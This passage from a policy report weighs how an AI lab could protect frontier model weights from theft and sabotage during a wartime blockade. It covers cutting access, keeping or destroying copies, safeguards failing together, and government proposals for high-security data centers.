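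| Move copies | Small loss, if service continues | Possible interruption | Researchers may have to wait for access |
| Destroy copies | Less capacity to serve customers | Fewer spares if a site is hit | Old versions are no longer available for comparison |
| Halt training | The next product is late | The next model is late | More chips and time for testing |

Cutting access is quick but expensive. A lab that earned $50 billion a year from selling access would lose about $137 million a day, or $8.2 billion over a 60-day blockade. Companies that use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software would also lose access, when they might need it most. Cutting off only risky customers would be cheaper, but the lab would have to identify them first, which Anthropic could not do quickly enough in June 2026.

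The model a thief would most want is unreleased and has no customers, so a lab could disconnect it at the first sign of danger and lose almost no revenue.

Isolation would slow safety research. Under the SL5 draft, researchers who study a model's internal workings would need approval for each new method before trying it on the weights. The delay could be dangerous if the armed forces had just begun using the model for a new task.

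Ukraine's experience suggests that moving data in an emergency is practical. A week before the 2022 invasion, its parliament changed the law to let government data leave the country. By June, Ukraine had moved more than 10 petabytes to Amazon's cloud, partly on portable storage devices. That is about 5,000 times the size of a 2-terabyte model. But Ukraine was mainly trying to save its data from destruction, whereas a lab also has to protect every copy from theft. RAND's examples of poorly guarded copies include a stolen laptop that held personal data on 17.5 million American veterans and service members.

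Keeping more copies of a model makes theft more likely but makes it less likely that sabotage destroys them all. Suppose that each copy independently has a 2 percent chance of being stolen in a crisis and a 20 percent chance of being destroyed. With three copies, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 6 percent, and the chance that all three are destroyed is 0.8 percent. With five, the figures are about 10 percent and 0.03 percent. A lab that wanted to balance the two risks might keep three copies and delete the rest, though serving a popular model takes many more than that. If an enemy was about to capture a site, the lab could destroy the encryption keys faster than it could erase the drives.

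Halting a training run is the hardest measure to justify. A lab that stopped for a 60-day blockade would delay its model by as much as a successful attack on the data center might. Stopping makes sense if the lab has found an intruder in the training system and fears the model could be corrupted, or if it urgently needs the chips to serve the military. Otherwise it would probably do better to keep training and store the latest saved copy of the model somewhere safe.

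### When safeguards fail together

So far the assumptions have failed one at a time, but in a war several could fail in the same week. Suppose a lab has eight layers of security, as RAND recommends for SL5, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all eight fail is one in 100 million. If there is also a 5 percent chance of an emergency that raises each layer's chance of failing to 60 percent, the chance that all eight fail rises to about one in 1,200, almost entirely because of the emergency. Adding a ninth layer of the same kind would help much less than keeping the first eight working in an emergency such as a blackout.

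RAND describes attackers who sabotage an important service because they expect the staff to bypass security while fixing it, for example by connecting outside equipment to an isolated system. Isolation can also fail by accident, even on the US government's classified networks. One expert told RAND that these networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year. At that rate, about 49 would occur during a 60-day blockade.

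A plausible sequence starts with a power failure at the lab's main site. The staff restore the model from a backup in a rented data center with weaker controls. Two of the people who must approve access are stranded in another city, so a manager waives the two-person rule. An unvetted contractor comes in to repair the network. Meanwhile, military commanders are asking when the model will be back. An intruder who has waited for months outside the protected network may now reach the weights, and the resulting alerts look like more side effects of the power failure.

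Each decision to relax security could be reasonable by itself. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls and can describe unusual access as a business need. During a war they could call it a military need, and few employees would want to refuse. Labs already weigh security against speed in peacetime. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy that gives "substantial costs to innovation" as a reason against stronger protection for some models.

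A lab can decide in advance which rules nobody may waive, and name deputies in several cities so that it rarely needs to waive the others. It can also rehearse restoring the model with all the controls in place to find out how long that takes. If it takes two days, the military should know that before it depends on the model for anything more urgent. Strict rules will sometimes keep a model offline after what was only an ordinary power failure. The military may reasonably accept that risk for some models and not for others, but it should decide before the crisis.

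### Preparing before the crisis

IFP has published the most detailed proposal for government preparation, written by researchers who worked on RAND's security levels. It calls for a two-to-three-year national effort, led by the White House, to make SL5 available to the labs. The government would fund research on secure chips and software, help screen staff, and test the most important AI systems by attacking them every quarter. After a few small pilot sites, it would build full-scale secure data centers at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

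The price is high for a security program, but one of the largest AI data centers can cost as much. The objection that the program would slow AI progress is harder to answer. As IFP says, having the government develop the protections would not itself slow progress, because nobody would have to use them yet, but using them would slow a lab considerably. The timetable also looks optimistic, since Gekker and colleagues estimate that SL5 would take five years or more.

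The pilot sites could be useful much sooner. They would run finished models but not train new ones, and in an emergency they could house a model whose importance the government discovered only after training. A site with 1,500 accelerators could run about a hundred copies of a 2-terabyte model, which might be enough to serve the most important military users while the lab's other sites were offline.

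IFP wants the government to own the full-scale data centers and run them with private companies, much as it does its national laboratories. This would give officials great power over who could use the strongest models, and the sites' security would keep out journalists as well as spies. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a company's executives could secretly make a model serve their own interests, and officials could do the same at a government-run site.

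A partnership between several countries could limit that power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States lead a project with its allies and private companies to train frontier models at heavily secured facilities. He argues that it would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or one country. But more partners means more people to vet, and Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos as part of an allied team. Concentrating the work would give a saboteur fewer sites to attack, and a rival might see the project as the bid for dominance that it had threatened to stop. Belfield says such institutions may take years or decades to build, and that the case for them would be weaker if AI progress came to depend less on huge amounts of computing power.

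Existing American policy is more modest. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends standards for high-security AI data centers and a center where companies can share threat information. These recommendations are sensible, but the plan neither funds construction nor binds companies. Defense law has more force over companies that want military contracts. Gekker and colleagues cite Section 1627, a proposal for the 2026 defense authorization act, which would set security requirements for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon, covering insider threats, suppliers and staff. They list enforcement and the protection of trade secrets among the questions it left open. A lab without military contracts could presumably ignore it.

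Lohn prefers binding rules for all large developers that can afford to comply. If Congress won't pass a law, he suggests that CISA might be able to order security measures, as the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has done for pipelines. The TSA issued its first pipeline order in May 2021, about three weeks after criminals hacked Colonial Pipeline and the company shut down the main fuel line to the East Coast. A similar order could therefore come within a 60-day blockade, but it could require only what a lab can do in the time left. CISA would also need enough staff to check that the labs had complied.
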